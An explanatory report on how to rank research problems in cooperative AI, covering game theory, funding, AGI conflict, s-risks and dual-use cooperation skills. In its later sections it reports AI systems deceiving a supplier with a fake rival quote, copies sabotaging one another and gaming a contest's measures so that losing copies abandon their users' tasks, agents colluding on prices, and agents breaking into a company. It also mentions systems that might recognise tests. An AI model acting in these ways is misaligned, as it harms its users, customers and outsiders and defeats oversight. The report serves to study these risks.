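# Choosing research problems in cooperative AI: importance, tractability and neglectedness

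## What cooperative AI studies and why its problems must be ranked

Cooperative AI is the study of how artificial intelligence can help agents reach outcomes that are better for all of them, and of what goes wrong when AI systems interact. An agent is anything that makes choices: a person, a company, a government, or a program that acts somewhat independently of the people who run it. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) gave the field its name and much of its vocabulary. It describes cooperation problems as situations in which agents could improve their joint welfare but cannot easily do so, with examples ranging from motorists in heavy traffic to governments preparing for a pandemic. Some researchers build software agents that can negotiate, keep promises or drive among strangers. Others build tools for people, such as translation or software for group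 decisions, and others take the viewpoint of a planner who wants to change the rules under which a whole population interacts.

Suppose two AI assistants book restaurant tables in the same town for different people. Each can reserve one table, which we'll call cooperating, or reserve a table at every restaurant and cancel the spares later, which we'll call defecting. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) mentions making the extra reservations as a plausible near-term abuse, though a very low-stakes one. The table below shows the payoffs Dafoe and colleagues use for the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best-known game of this kind. Assistant A's payoff comes first in each cell.

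| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| **A defects** | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

If B cooperates, A gets 1 by cooperating and 1.5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets −0.5 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. A therefore gets half a point more by defecting whatever B does, and the same holds for B. So two assistants that each serve their own client faithfully, with no malfunction, both get 0 when both could have got 1. Cooperation is easier to sustain if the two meet repeatedly with no fixed end. Against a partner that never cooperates again after one betrayal, a defector gains half a point once and then forgoes a full point in every later round. Defecting therefore leaves it worse off unless it values each round at less than a third of the one before.

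An agent's principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. The restaurant case is a multi-principal setting, because the assistants answer to different people and nobody controls both. It is also mixed-motive, because the clients' interests partly agree and partly conflict. A setting can have several principals with little conflict between them. For example, Hammond and colleagues observe that two self-driving cars with different owners have nearly identical interests, since a collision would harm both far more than either could gain by pushing ahead.

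Mixed-motive situations cover a wide range between pure common interest, where whatever helps one agent helps the others, and pure conflict, where one side's gain is always the other's loss and cooperation is impossible. If payoffs are reduced to simple rankings, two players with two options each can face 144 distinct games, and Dafoe and colleagues point out that the great majority contain some common interest. They believe pure conflict is uncommon in real life too, but they have not measured this, and the count of possible games doesn't show how often each one occurs. AI's most famous multi-agent successes nevertheless come from games of pure conflict. Larson, who co-wrote the 2020 survey, lists backgammon, chess, Go and poker among them in the lecture *Cooperative AI*, and warns that having several agents is not the same as having cooperation.

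### Four groups of abilities

Dafoe and colleagues sort what cooperation requires into understanding, communication, commitment and institutions, and they use small games to show where each is needed.

Understanding is the ability to predict what actions will lead to, and what other agents will do, want and believe. For example, suppose two researchers are choosing what to work on. The first strictly prefers problem C and would like company on it, while the second is happy with C or D as long as they work together. If the second misreads the first and picks D, both are worse off. Knowing the first researcher's preference is enough for the second to avoid this mistake.

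In other games the players know each other's preferences and still fail to reach the best outcome. Two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but a hunter who tries it alone does worst, so each may settle for a hare. Communication works here because a hunter who announces "stag" and convinces the other does best by then hunting the stag.

Communication helps less when interests conflict. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve, so a driver who hears "I am going straight" may pretend not to have heard. Commitment, the ability to make a promise or a threat credible, helps more. If one driver visibly cannot turn the wheel, the other's only sensible choice is to swerve. In the restaurant game, assistant A could bind itself to book a single table if and only if B does the same, and B would then gain nothing by hoarding. Contracts, sunk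 costs and a reputation worth protecting can all make commitments credible.

Institutions are rules that shape behaviour from outside any single encounter. They range from the convention of driving on one side of the road to courts and constitutions. If a town's restaurants charged for late cancellations, they would change the payoffs. Dafoe and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon's conjecture that changing the game in this way is the harder and more important kind of cooperation problem.

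### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

The 2020 survey covered what agents need to cooperate. Hammond and colleagues instead started with failures and sorted them by the agents' goals and by whether cooperation is desirable.

Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but choose incompatible actions. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI, on the American convention of pulling right for an emergency vehicle, and another on an Indian convention of pulling left. They gave both copies descriptions of the same road scenes. The pair failed in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and the researchers deliberately trained the copies on conflicting conventions, so the experiment shows that the failure can happen, but not how common it would be on real roads.

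"Conflict" here means any outcome in a mixed-motive setting that could have been better for some agent without being worse for any other, so it includes a fished-out lake as well as a war. Fishing in a shared lake is one of three scenarios in GovSim, a test in which Piatti and colleagues (2024) had groups of language-model agents share a resource that collapses if they take too much. Even the most advanced of the 15 models tested prevented collapse in only 54% of cases. These were 2024 models, so the score should not be taken to describe current ones.

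Collusion is cooperation that outsiders have good reason not to want, usually because it harms them. German petrol stations began widely adopting price-setting algorithms in 2017. Assad and colleagues found in a 2020 working paper that adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors, and by 9% in non-monopoly markets generally. Hammond and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the algorithms learned to collude at drivers' expense. Collusion would raise margins, but higher margins alone do not show how the algorithms arrived at them.

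### Where the field stops

One charity, the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF), provides much of the field's money and has done a good deal to define the field. Six researchers, including Dafoe and Larson, announced it in a commentary in *Nature* on 4 May 2021. According to the University of Waterloo's summary, the commentary called on AI researchers to work with the social, behavioural and natural sciences that already study cooperation. The initial commitment of $15 million came from the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit that is now Macroscopic Ventures, according to the *Cooperative AI Foundation* entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists. Dafoe sits on the charity's board, Larson and Hughes advise it, and Hammond is its research director. When the foundation and the two surveys agree about what belongs in the field, the agreement is largely among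 the same group of people.

The Cooperative AI Foundation typically funds work on problems that involve several artificial agents, or several people and at least one artificial agent, according to its call for proposals, *Research Grants 2025* (2025).

Cooperative AI generally leaves out the problem of aligning one AI agent with one person, that is, getting the agent to want what the person intends, even though the pair technically makes two agents. Dafoe and colleagues argue that alignment is a "vertical" problem with a clear principal at the top, whereas cooperative AI concerns "horizontal" problems among several principals whose preferences all count, and takes those preferences as given. If alignment succeeds, the person and the machine want the same thing and have nothing left to bargain over. But solving the vertical problem does not solve the horizontal one. Both restaurant assistants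 are perfectly aligned with their clients and still end at 0, 0. The two fields overlap somewhat, since Dafoe and colleagues count methods for learning a person's preferences among the problems of understanding, and alignment researchers work on the same methods.

Problems between agents with identical goals are part of the field but rank low, because the foundation believes the most important cooperation failures occur between agents with different objectives. Hammond and colleagues give some grounds for this belief. Agents with a common goal have no motive to lie to one another, so their problems should shrink as AI gets better at communicating and reasoning about others. Conflict and collusion arise from the agents' objectives themselves, and more capable agents may make them worse.

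One can object that shared-goal failures may persist where decisions take a split second or communication is impractical, and that they affect the systems people run today. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a 2026 call issued jointly with other funders, acknowledges that most present-day cases involve teams of agents under a single principal. But a company that runs such a team bears many of the losses from its failures and can retrain every member, so it has the motive and the means to fix them without a charity's help. This argument is weaker where the losses fall on outsiders.

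The foundation supports "AI for cooperation" but generally not "cooperation for AI". Software that helps a large population of citizens find common ground qualifies, because it uses AI to help people cooperate. A scheme to help rival laboratories agree on how to build AI is cooperation for AI, so it generally does not qualify. An AI system that helped governments negotiate over AI would presumably qualify, even though the talks were about AI, because the system would be helping the governments cooperate.

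A problem can belong to the field without ranking high in it. The 2020 survey opens with the example of self-driving cars, but in its 2025 call the Cooperative AI Foundation lists coordination between autonomous vehicles as the kind of narrow application it is less excited about. Individual calls can also be narrower than the field. The foundation's list of exclusions for the 2026 joint call includes AI for human cooperation and solutions that depend on one overseer controlling every agent, so a mediation tool that is ineligible for that call may still be good cooperative AI.

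### Dozens of problems and a few years

Even within these limits, the field has far more work than its researchers can do. In the overview of their survey, Hammond and colleagues list 40 open research directions, from detecting collusion to designing secure protocols for agents, and many of these could occupy several research groups. A doctorate leaves perhaps three years for research. The foundation's 2025 grants last at most two years, or twelve months on the early-career track, and the 2026 joint grants last one to two years.

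Money is also short. The joint fund holds up to $10 million, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026); ARIA is a British government research agency. The full $10 million would pay for ten projects at the upper limit of $1 million, or 33 at the lower tier's limit of $300,000. Even if every project took a different one of the 40 listed directions, some would get nothing.

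Students, academics, laboratories and funders all have to choose among these problems. In *Prioritisation*, the last unit of the Cooperative AI Foundation's introductory course, students draft a personal research agenda and then argue for an area that the foundation should move up its own list. Academics decide which proposal to write and which doctoral students to take on. Laboratories decide where to put their staff. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) describes a decade spent on making individual models more capable and safe, and presents interacting agents as the next concern. Funders choose among the projects that all these people propose. Because a funder can support a dozen projects and a student has only one thesis to write, the same risky problem may be a sensible choice for the funder and a poor one for the student.

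Discussions of which problems to work on focus mainly on three considerations. Importance is how much good solving the problem would do. Tractability is how much of the problem a given increase in effort would solve. Neglectedness is how little effort the problem gets now and would get without the extra contribution. These considerations come from philanthropic grantmaking, where donors with a fixed budget must compare causes that have little in common. Some grantmakers multiply the three into a single estimate. The Cooperative AI Foundation says it follows other philanthropic organisations in using them, while keeping in mind that scientific progress is hard to predict and that curiosity drives much of the best work.

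Tractability is familiar to any scientist, but the foundation notes that importance and neglectedness, as it uses them, differ from how academics usually choose problems. A theorem can be important within its discipline without making AI systems any more cooperative. An academic may be drawn to a problem because several groups are racing to solve it, while the foundation sees the race as a sign that somebody will solve the problem without the foundation's money.

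## Importance: which cooperation failures matter most, and whether research can change them

How important it is to work on a cooperation failure depends on how bad the failure would be, how likely it is, and whether technical research would change either. Double-booked restaurants are likely but do little harm. A war that AI systems start by mistake could kill millions of people, but nobody knows how likely one is. A war that a government wants and orders its AI systems to fight would be terrible and is quite possible, but better bargaining software would probably not prevent it.

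Some invented figures show how the answers combine. Suppose a common failure has a 50% chance of doing $1 million of damage, and research would halve that chance. The research is worth $250,000. Now suppose a rare failure has a 1% chance of doing $1 billion of damage, and research would lower the chance only to 0.95%. That research is worth $500,000. But if the true chance of the rare failure is 0.1%, and research lowers it by the same proportion, the research is worth $50,000, which is less than the research on the common failure. Nobody can reliably tell 1% from 0.1% for a kind of conflict that has never happened, so any ranking of rare disasters depends heavily on judgement.

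The importance of a research problem depends partly on whether a result would change the outcome, while tractability concerns whether researchers can obtain that result. In the 2026 joint call from the Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners, reviewers assess what a project would achieve if successful under "potential impact" and judge its feasibility separately.

### What the Cooperative AI Foundation counts as important

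The Cooperative AI Foundation calls a research area important if it is likely to contribute substantially to the cooperative intelligence of advanced AI systems, for the benefit of all. "Advanced AI systems" covers today's leading systems, the powerful systems the foundation expects in the next 10 to 20 years, and the networks of people and organisations around them. "Cooperative intelligence" means the skills that promote cooperation between people, machines or organisations. The foundation admits that researchers have not yet fully defined these skills, so two reviewers could apply the criterion quite differently.

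A result that matters a great deal within its academic field may still not be among the foundation's highest priorities. Suppose a game theorist proves that a known result about two players holds for any number of players. Colleagues may cite the proof for decades. The foundation would want to know what an AI developer could do differently because of it, and a developer might not be able to use the proof at all if it requires every player to know everyone else's payoffs.

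Requiring research to be relevant to advanced AI can exclude good work. Researchers now base their accounts of AI conflict on Fearon's 1995 article about why rational states go to war, but a funder who applied this requirement at the time would probably have rejected the article.

In its 2025 call, the Cooperative AI Foundation says it is especially excited about work with a clear path to positive impact at a very large scale. One of its two examples is AI tools for collective decisions that could demonstrably scale to vast populations and allow deeper democratic engagement. The other is technical research on avoiding the most severe conflicts involving AI systems, which armed forces increasingly use in high-stakes situations.

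This gives a low rank to coordination between autonomous vehicles, even though safer traffic could save many lives. Much of that benefit would come from cars that drive well on their own, whatever other cars do. Coordination would add only part of it, and a method for merging lanes may be useless for anything else. The case for a higher rank would be stronger if a vehicle project produced a method that also worked for agents with seriously conflicting interests.

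### One project's path to impact

A path to impact is the chain of steps from a research result to a change in the world. Writing it out forces a researcher to say who would use the result and what they would then do.

One example is a project by Sophia Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, which gave her 639,830 Swedish kronor for 2025–2026, she aims to develop practical ways of measuring how good AI systems are at coercion, and to model the risks at different levels of this ability. The table continues from there to the point where someone outside the university would benefit. The later steps and the possible failures are a reconstruction, and Hatz might draw the chain differently.

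| Step | Where the chain could break |
|---|---|
| Hatz defines what counts as a coercive capability. | The definition may also cover the ability to make credible promises, which cooperation needs. |
| She builds a test that measures it. | A system may score low because the test is poor, or because it recognises that it is in a test. |
| She estimates how much risk goes with each score. | There may be too few real cases of AI coercion to estimate from. |
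| A developer or regulator adopts the test. | Developers may prefer their own tests, and the law may not require any. |
| A high score changes a decision, so that the developer retrains or restricts the system. | Competitors may be about to release something similar, or the developer would have acted anyway. |
| Fewer people or governments suffer coercion. | Attackers may switch to another system. |

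If each of the six steps has an 80% chance of holding once the earlier ones have, the whole chain has about a 26% chance of holding. At 50% per step, that chance is less than 2%. A 2% chance of preventing a very large harm may still be worth this sum, but estimating each step separately shows where more effort would help most. If the definition and the test are likely to succeed but no developer is likely to adopt them, Hatz would gain more by involving a developer's testing team early than by refining the test.

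A chain of this kind understates the value of projects whose results have uses that nobody planned. For example, other researchers could use a good measure of coercion to check whether a training method meant to improve cooperation also makes threats more effective. Counting every imaginable use would be a mistake, though, because almost any project would then look important.

### The case for work on conflict between advanced AI systems

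Jesse Clifton made the most detailed argument for ranking AI conflict among the most important cooperation failures when he was at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that tries to prevent extreme suffering. He is now a trustee of the Cooperative AI Foundation and a grantmaker at Macroscopic Ventures, which funded the foundation, so his agreement with the foundation is not independent support.

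In *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, Clifton (2020) starts from the premise that AI may bring a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He does not claim to know when, but he argues that the potential consequences are large enough to justify work now.

The argument also assumes more than one powerful actor, since a single dominant one would have no one to fight. Clifton writes that a world with one dominant actor seems preferable at first glance, at least for avoiding conflict, but that research on international relations complicates this picture. *The Polarity Problem* argues that worlds with several powerful AI systems tend to be safer. The two positions are compatible, because a dominant system could avoid conflict and still be dangerous if it had bad goals and no rival could stop it. If policymakers come to favour a spread of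 power for that reason, conflict between those powers becomes a more important problem.

Clifton's next premise is that these actors could fail to cooperate even if all of them were rational. He uses a definition of a social dilemma that shows the sources of failure. Let R be each player's payoff when both cooperate and P the payoff when both defect. Let T be the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, and S the payoff for cooperating with a defector. The game is a social dilemma if R is greater than P, R is greater than S, 2R is greater than T + S, and at least one of greed (T − R) and fear (P − S) is positive.

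In the restaurant game, greed and fear both equal 0.5, so an assistant has a reason to hoard whether or not it trusts the other. In Clifton's version of the stag hunt, R = 3, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, so greed is −1 and fear is 1. A hunter's only reason to abandon the stag is that the other hunter might do so. Reassurance can therefore solve the stag hunt, but the restaurant assistants need a binding agreement or a later penalty.

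War is harder to explain, because fighting destroys things that both sides could have divided. Fearon gives three explanations: the sides cannot credibly commit to a settlement, each has private information and a reason to misrepresent it, or they cannot divide what they are fighting over. Clifton, following later work, doubts the third. Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth 100 to each, one has a 60% chance of winning a war, and fighting would reduce each one's payoff by 20. Their average payoffs from war would be 40 and 20. If both trusted a simulator that gave the same 60% chance, they could let one simulated war decide who gets the territory, and their average payoffs would be 60 and 40. This works only if the loser honours the result, so the commitment problem remains.

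Two further premises connect this theory to AI. The first is that the losses from failed bargains may grow massively as the actors become more capable. The second is that machines may differ from people in how well they can make credible commitments, modify themselves or build successors, and model one another. Clifton concludes that existing theories of cooperation need new tools. One question he lists for his own group is whether and how such theoretical research translates into AI governance.

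Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) took up whether research could change the outcome in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference*. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with abilities as broad as a person's. They compare work aimed specifically at conflict with ordinary work on alignment and capabilities, and argue that conflict work makes a difference only if both of these conditions hold:

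1. AGIs will not always avoid conflict, even though it is materially costly.
2. Intent alignment, meaning that AI systems try to do what their overseers want, is either insufficient for avoiding the conflict or unnecessary for reducing its risk.

Each condition can hold in two ways.

| Condition | It holds if at least one of these is true |
|---|---|
| AGIs will not always avoid conflict | **Conflict isn't costly:** there is no outcome that all the AGIs in the dispute would prefer to conflict. |
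| | **Capabilities aren't sufficient:** AGIs capable enough to engage in conflict that is costly for them would not also be capable enough to avoid it. |
| Alignment does not make conflict work redundant | **Intent alignment isn't sufficient:** alignment, together with the capabilities that aligned systems would very likely have, does not prevent conflict that their overseers would reject on reflection. |
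| | **Intent alignment isn't necessary:** even if alignment fails, people can still intervene on an AI system to reduce the risk of conflict. |

"Costly" in the table means costly from the AGIs' point of view. Two AGIs that both enjoyed fighting might not count a war as costly, although people would. The conditions also cover only "unendorsed" conflict, which results from decisions that none of the AIs' human principals would endorse after appropriate reflection. They therefore exclude a war that a government would still want after such reflection.

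These are necessary conditions, so meeting them does not prove that anyone should fund the work. Clifton and colleagues assume, without arguing for it, that expected losses from catastrophic conflict are high enough to deserve attention. They expect real disagreements to be about quantities, such as how likely different conflicts are and how well particular interventions work. For example, someone who gives the first condition a 30% chance, and the second a 40% chance if the first holds, should think there is at most a 12% chance that conflict work could matter.

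### Would capable agents avoid costly conflict unaided?

If both sides lose from a fight, agents intelligent enough to wage one might also be able to make a deal instead. Allan Dafoe coined the name "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis" for the claim that sufficiently advanced AI will be extremely good at cooperating with other advanced AI. If this is true, AGIs would work out how to avoid costly conflict even without research on the problem.

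The hypothesis has a plausible mechanism. Suppose a country can settle a dispute and get 50, or attack and get 100 if its rival gives in but lose 50 if the rival fights back. Attacking has the higher expected payoff if the rival will give in more than two-thirds of the time. A country that puts the chance at 80% would attack, and a fifth of such attacks would lead to a war that leaves both sides worse off than a settlement. If the country knew that its rival would fight, it would settle.

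Clifton explains in *When would AGIs engage in conflict* that AGIs may be able to provide this kind of proof in ways that people can't. An AGI could make a copy of itself and let its rival inspect the copy. Two AGIs could also commit to a treaty by jointly building a successor whose goal is to carry it out.

Clifton replies that these abilities may come too late. Early AGIs may be able to start destructive conflicts before they can design successors or examine a rival's inner workings. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, so AIs can already do some damage, though those agents weren't fighting a rival's AI. Even an AGI that could make itself more transparent might choose not to if the work took months and a competitor could use that time to get ahead. And some facts may be impractical to prove at any level of ability. For example, if detailed simulation is the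 only way to learn how willing a vast civilisation of AIs is to fight, inspecting it may take too much computing power.

These replies describe possibilities, and Clifton does not estimate how long the dangerous period would last. It could be short if the ability to make peace arrived soon after the ability to make war.

Agents can also fail to agree even if they can prove anything they like to each other. Suppose two AGIs must divide 100 units, and each commits to accept no less than 60 before learning what the other has done. Because both commitments are perfectly credible, the two cannot agree, though each may have acted sensibly given its guess about the other. Clifton mentions a partial remedy in which agents also commit to a fallback bargaining procedure in case their first demands are incompatible. They would have to set this up in advance, so how to design such fallbacks is a specific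 problem for research.

The objection also assumes that the agents dislike conflict. An agent that puts half as much weight on harming its rival as on avoiding harm to itself will treat a war in which each side loses 20 as a loss of only 10. Clifton thinks an agent is quite unlikely to be so spiteful that war is no loss to it at all, but milder spite still leaves fewer settlements that it would prefer to fighting. Training could produce such spite if developers keep whichever agent scores best relative to its opponents, because an agent that gives up one point to make an opponent lose three will get ahead. Developers could avoid this by changing how they select agents, although they'd have to do so without making the agents less competitive.

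The objection is therefore strongest for mature agents that can inspect one another and have time to bargain. It gives researchers some reason to work on problems that arise early, such as hasty commitments and training that rewards spite, rather than design proof systems that mature AGIs could invent themselves.

### Would aligned agents solve cooperation for us?

Many causes of AI conflict look like ordinary alignment failures. If an AI picks up spite that its developers never wanted, they have failed to align it. An aligned AI should also ask its overseer before doing anything irreversible, such as starting a war. On this view, alignment research would prevent conflict, and money for cooperative AI would be better spent on alignment.

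Clifton and colleagues describe several ways aligned systems could still end up in a conflict their overseers would reject. Developers may lock in designs that can't share information or make commitments well enough. AI systems may unintentionally distort the preferences of the people they serve; for example, an overseer who hears only one side of a dispute may gradually become harder to satisfy. A catastrophe may also leave overseers unable to correct an AI that has misunderstood what they want.

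*Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction* makes a broader version of this reply. Aligned agents inherit their principals' conflicts, as the restaurant assistants did, and the article adds that they will act far too quickly for existing human methods of settling disputes. It concludes that no AI can resolve these conflicts, because the people affected must endorse the process, and they will only do so if the procedures are democratic.

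The claim about speed is doubtful, because a principal who fears escalation would want its agent to slow down, and an aligned agent would do so, at least if slowing down did not let a faster rival win. The conclusion about AI mediators is also doubtful, because people who disagree sometimes accept an arbitrator they chose together, and they might accept an AI chosen the same way.

Another version of the objection is that research on conflict should wait for aligned AI assistants, which, if they arrive, could probably do it much faster than people can today. This is a good reason to postpone some questions, but not those that bear on decisions people and their first capable assistants will make before anyone has done the research.

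Clifton proposes an "overseer's manual" for such decisions, with advice on which kinds of reasoning about commitments to encourage or discourage in an AI. The manual would only need to help early teams of people and aligned AIs avoid making a catastrophic commitment before they have thought it through, which would not require solving the theory of bargaining. It could still fail if nobody read it, or if a rival's demands left no time to follow it.

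Clifton and colleagues suggest that even if alignment fails altogether, coarse changes to an AI's training could still make it less spiteful or less fond of risk. Developers would have to make these changes before the AI starts behaving well merely to get through training. Clifton and colleagues argue that making the AI less aggressive could matter even if people have permanently lost control, because it could make outcomes worse than extinction less likely. How much weight that argument deserves depends on what a person values.

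### Extreme suffering and the ranking

Clifton and colleagues note that the case for work on AGI conflict seems stronger for people who prioritize preventing s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an enormous scale. Threats are the main link between AGI conflict and s-risks. An agent that wants a concession may threaten whatever its target cares about most. If the target cares about the suffering of others, the agent may threaten to cause suffering. It then has a reason to carry out the threat if it wants others to believe its later ones.

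Clifton describes a proposed defence that gives an AI a "surrogate goal". The AI would treat a threat to do something harmless, such as simulating clouds, exactly as seriously as a threat against what its overseer really values. A threatener could then use the harmless threat just as effectively, and carrying it out if bargaining broke down would hurt nobody.

*CLR's work on multi-agent systems*, a post about research at the Center on Long-Term Risk, ranks several s-risks in which agents deliberately cause suffering among the largest s-risks in expectation. It presents designing AI systems to be more cooperative as one of the most promising ways to reduce them. On those premises, bargaining failures and threats are among the most important cooperation failures.

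The main counterargument is that a powerful AI that doesn't care about people might kill them because they are in its way, but would seldom have a reason to make them suffer. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* accepts that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction. It adds that reducing them is therefore less valuable for anyone who expects a surviving civilisation to be very good. Such a person would usually do better to work on alignment. But the guide also argues that very few people work on s-risks, and that avoiding the worst cases may be easier than fully solving alignment.

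Suppose one project would lower the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, and another would lower the chance of an outcome full of extreme suffering by 0.01 points. Someone who considers the two outcomes equally bad will value the extinction project ten times as much as the other, while someone who considers the suffering outcome a hundred times as bad will value the suffering project ten times as much. They may agree about every fact, so more evidence about AI would not settle their disagreement.

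Some people widen the definition of s-risks to make them seem more probable. If a civilisation spread across many galaxies and spent 0.01% of its resources on simulations that contained suffering minds, their suffering could exceed all the suffering in history. jonleighton and david-veldran (2026) argue in *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* that aligning AI with today's flawed values could lock in our neglect of suffering. Both arguments are reasons to worry about suffering, but neither scenario requires a failure of cooperation. For example, a civilisation at peace could run the simulations. Someone persuaded by these arguments might therefore choose to work on moral philosophy or the welfare of digital minds instead of cooperative AI.

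*CLR's work on multi-agent systems* also claims that making powerful systems more cooperative is valuable for everyone who wants to shape the long-run future. This is plausible for preventing accidental war, which is bad under almost any set of values. But people can all value the work without having reason to rank it equally high. A researcher who is unsure how much preventing extreme suffering matters has some reason to choose a problem that is important either way, such as incompatible commitments, which can lead to ordinary war as well as to threats being carried out.

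### AI that helps people cooperate

A rival view holds that the gains from using AI to help people cooperate matter as much as the risks from AI systems dealing with one another. The Cooperative AI Foundation (2024) observes in its 2024 strategy that many of the world's most important problems, including war and climate change, stem from failures of cooperation. It suggests that AI could help people handle large amounts of information, differing values and uncertain consequences, all of which make coordination harder. It believes AI might eventually help improve institutions and overcome problems as large as international conflict.

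This view has an advantage on likelihood because wars and climate change are already happening, so nobody has to forecast how AGIs will behave to believe the losses are real. The losses are also very large, although someone worried about extinction or extreme suffering may think AGI conflict could be far worse.

The view is weaker on whether technical research would change the outcome. Governments that negotiate over emissions already have translators, mediators and climate models, but each still gains by leaving the cuts to the others. Software that finds common ground can help people who have misunderstood one another, but it does less for people who understand each other and can't trust each other to keep a deal. In Clifton's terms, it may reduce fear without reducing greed. Software that checked whether countries were keeping their promises might do more, if they agreed to be monitored.

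Better cooperation among people would also help with nearly every other problem, including the safe development of AI. One objection is that working directly on a problem is often better than improving people's general ability to cooperate, and that studying existing institutions may be more useful than writing software. But technical ideas sometimes change how people make agreements. For example, a smart contract is a program that releases a payment automatically once agreed conditions are met, so two strangers can trade without relying on a court.

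The two kinds of problem also overlap. Clifton points out that catastrophic cooperation failures could occur without AGI, among people who use narrow but powerful AI tools. If two generals rely on AI advisers during a crisis, a method that lets each side verify the other's intentions would help the generals as well as their advisers. The trusted war simulator in his territory example would be an AI tool for human negotiators.

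A developer of a mediation tool can also test it on real people within a two-year grant, whereas nobody can yet test a treaty between AGIs. But if a few hundred volunteers enjoy using a discussion tool, a funder learns little about whether a country would accept a decision reached through it. A trial with two groups that have a real dispute, and something to lose by compromising, would provide much better evidence.

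## Differential progress: when better cooperation skills also do harm

A problem can be important, tractable and neglected and still be a bad one to solve, because people may use the solution to do harm. Suppose a small team could take a year or less to build a tool that works out, from a negotiator's messages, the worst deal that negotiator would accept, and nobody else is trying to build one. Many negotiations fail because neither side knows this about the other. But a swindler would want the tool as much as a mediator would. A full estimate of the problem's importance would subtract the harm to the swindler's victims, but a researcher who considers only how a result could do good will leave that harm out.

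The Cooperative AI Foundation gives two examples of abilities that can help agents cooperate but can also do harm: understanding other agents and making commitments. Both are among the four groups of abilities that Dafoe and colleagues think cooperation requires, so the field can't simply avoid them.

### Modelling others

Suppose a seller will take no less than 60 and a buyer will pay up to 100. A mediator with a tool that infers these limits could propose 80, which leaves each side 20 better off. If only the buyer has the tool, it can offer 61 and keep 39 of the 40. A buyer who also knows what the seller will believe can invent a rival offer. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 did something similar in a simulated business, falsely telling a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price.

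Modelling others can also make cooperation possible. In a Cooperative AI Foundation seminar (*Updates in Cooperative AI* series), Max Kleiman-Weiner presented an agent that infers what others are like and cooperates with those that seem to resemble it. In evolutionary simulations, the agent led to cooperation in a wider range of games and outcompeted simpler agents that did not model others.

Both uses appeared in an experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). Three copies of one model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, without knowing at first that the others existed. With every model tested, the copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other, for example with scripts that kept shutting down the others' programs. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and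 Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, which Anthropic attributes to these models' failure to consider the others' goals. With the newer Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce.

In several Mythos 5 runs, however, the copies held a contest to decide which language would win. In one run, the copy working in Rust looked for performance measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The others accepted the contest, lost, and gave up the tasks their users had set them. The Rust copy's understanding of the others helped it both to end the fight and to settle it in Rust's favour.

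### Commitment, and harm to outsiders

Suppose a criminal's AI threatens to wipe a hospital's records unless the hospital pays 40. Wiping them would cost the hospital 50 and the criminal 5. If the hospital refuses, the criminal gains nothing by going ahead, so the hospital can ignore the threat. But if the AI can visibly bind itself to wipe the records, the hospital is better off paying. The same ability would let the restaurant assistants promise each other to book one table each. In both cases an agent commits to something it would rather not do when the time comes.

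A promise can also harm people who are not party to it. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same product at the same wholesale cost, each trying to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board. The sellers cooperated well, but this was collusion because it came at their customers' expense. A researcher who scored only the sellers' payoffs would record it as a success.

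### Defining and measuring differential progress

The Cooperative AI Foundation's answer is to seek differential progress, which means significant progress on capabilities that raise social welfare in a wide range of environments, relative to progress on dual-use capabilities, such as those useful for deceiving, manipulating or disempowering others. Social welfare means how well everyone does, including the sellers' customers.

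The definition is relative, so a project can qualify even if it makes agents slightly better at deception, as long as it improves the beneficial abilities much more. This is a weakness when a small improvement in a dangerous ability is enough to cause a disaster.

Jesse Clifton and Sammy Martin made the case for this approach in a March 2022 seminar, "Differential Progress in Cooperative AI: Motivation and Measurement". Their abstract in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Directions in Cooperative AI* (2022) argues that the foundation should improve skills that robustly raise social welfare, and that knowing whether progress is differential requires a rigorous way to measure it. They described their own work on definition and measurement as early-stage.

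A simple measure, which is this report's own illustration, would be the change in everyone's total welfare when agents gain an ability. The invented figures below compare agents that can commit to anything with agents that can commit only to promises the other party has accepted.

| Setting | Bind themselves to anything | Bind themselves only to accepted promises |
|---|---|---|
| Two strangers share a job | +10 | +8 |
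| One agent could threaten another | −12 | 0 |
| Two sellers serve the public | −4 | −2 |
| **Average** | **−2** | **+2** |

Accepted promises are the better option because they rule out threats, including threats against a newcomer who undercuts the two sellers. They still do some harm, since the sellers can accept each other's promises to keep prices high.

The averages treat the three settings as equally common. If 80% of encounters were shared jobs and each of the other two kinds made up 10%, unrestricted commitment would score 6.4 and accepted promises 6.2. Someone who wanted an ability to be safe in many environments might still prefer accepted promises, because the worst result for accepted promises is −2, compared with −12 for unrestricted commitment.

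Adding up gains and losses can also hide harm. If the hospital pays the criminal 40, the hospital's loss and the criminal's gain cancel out, so a threat that always worked would appear harmless. A better measure would also record who loses and what happens when only one side has the ability.

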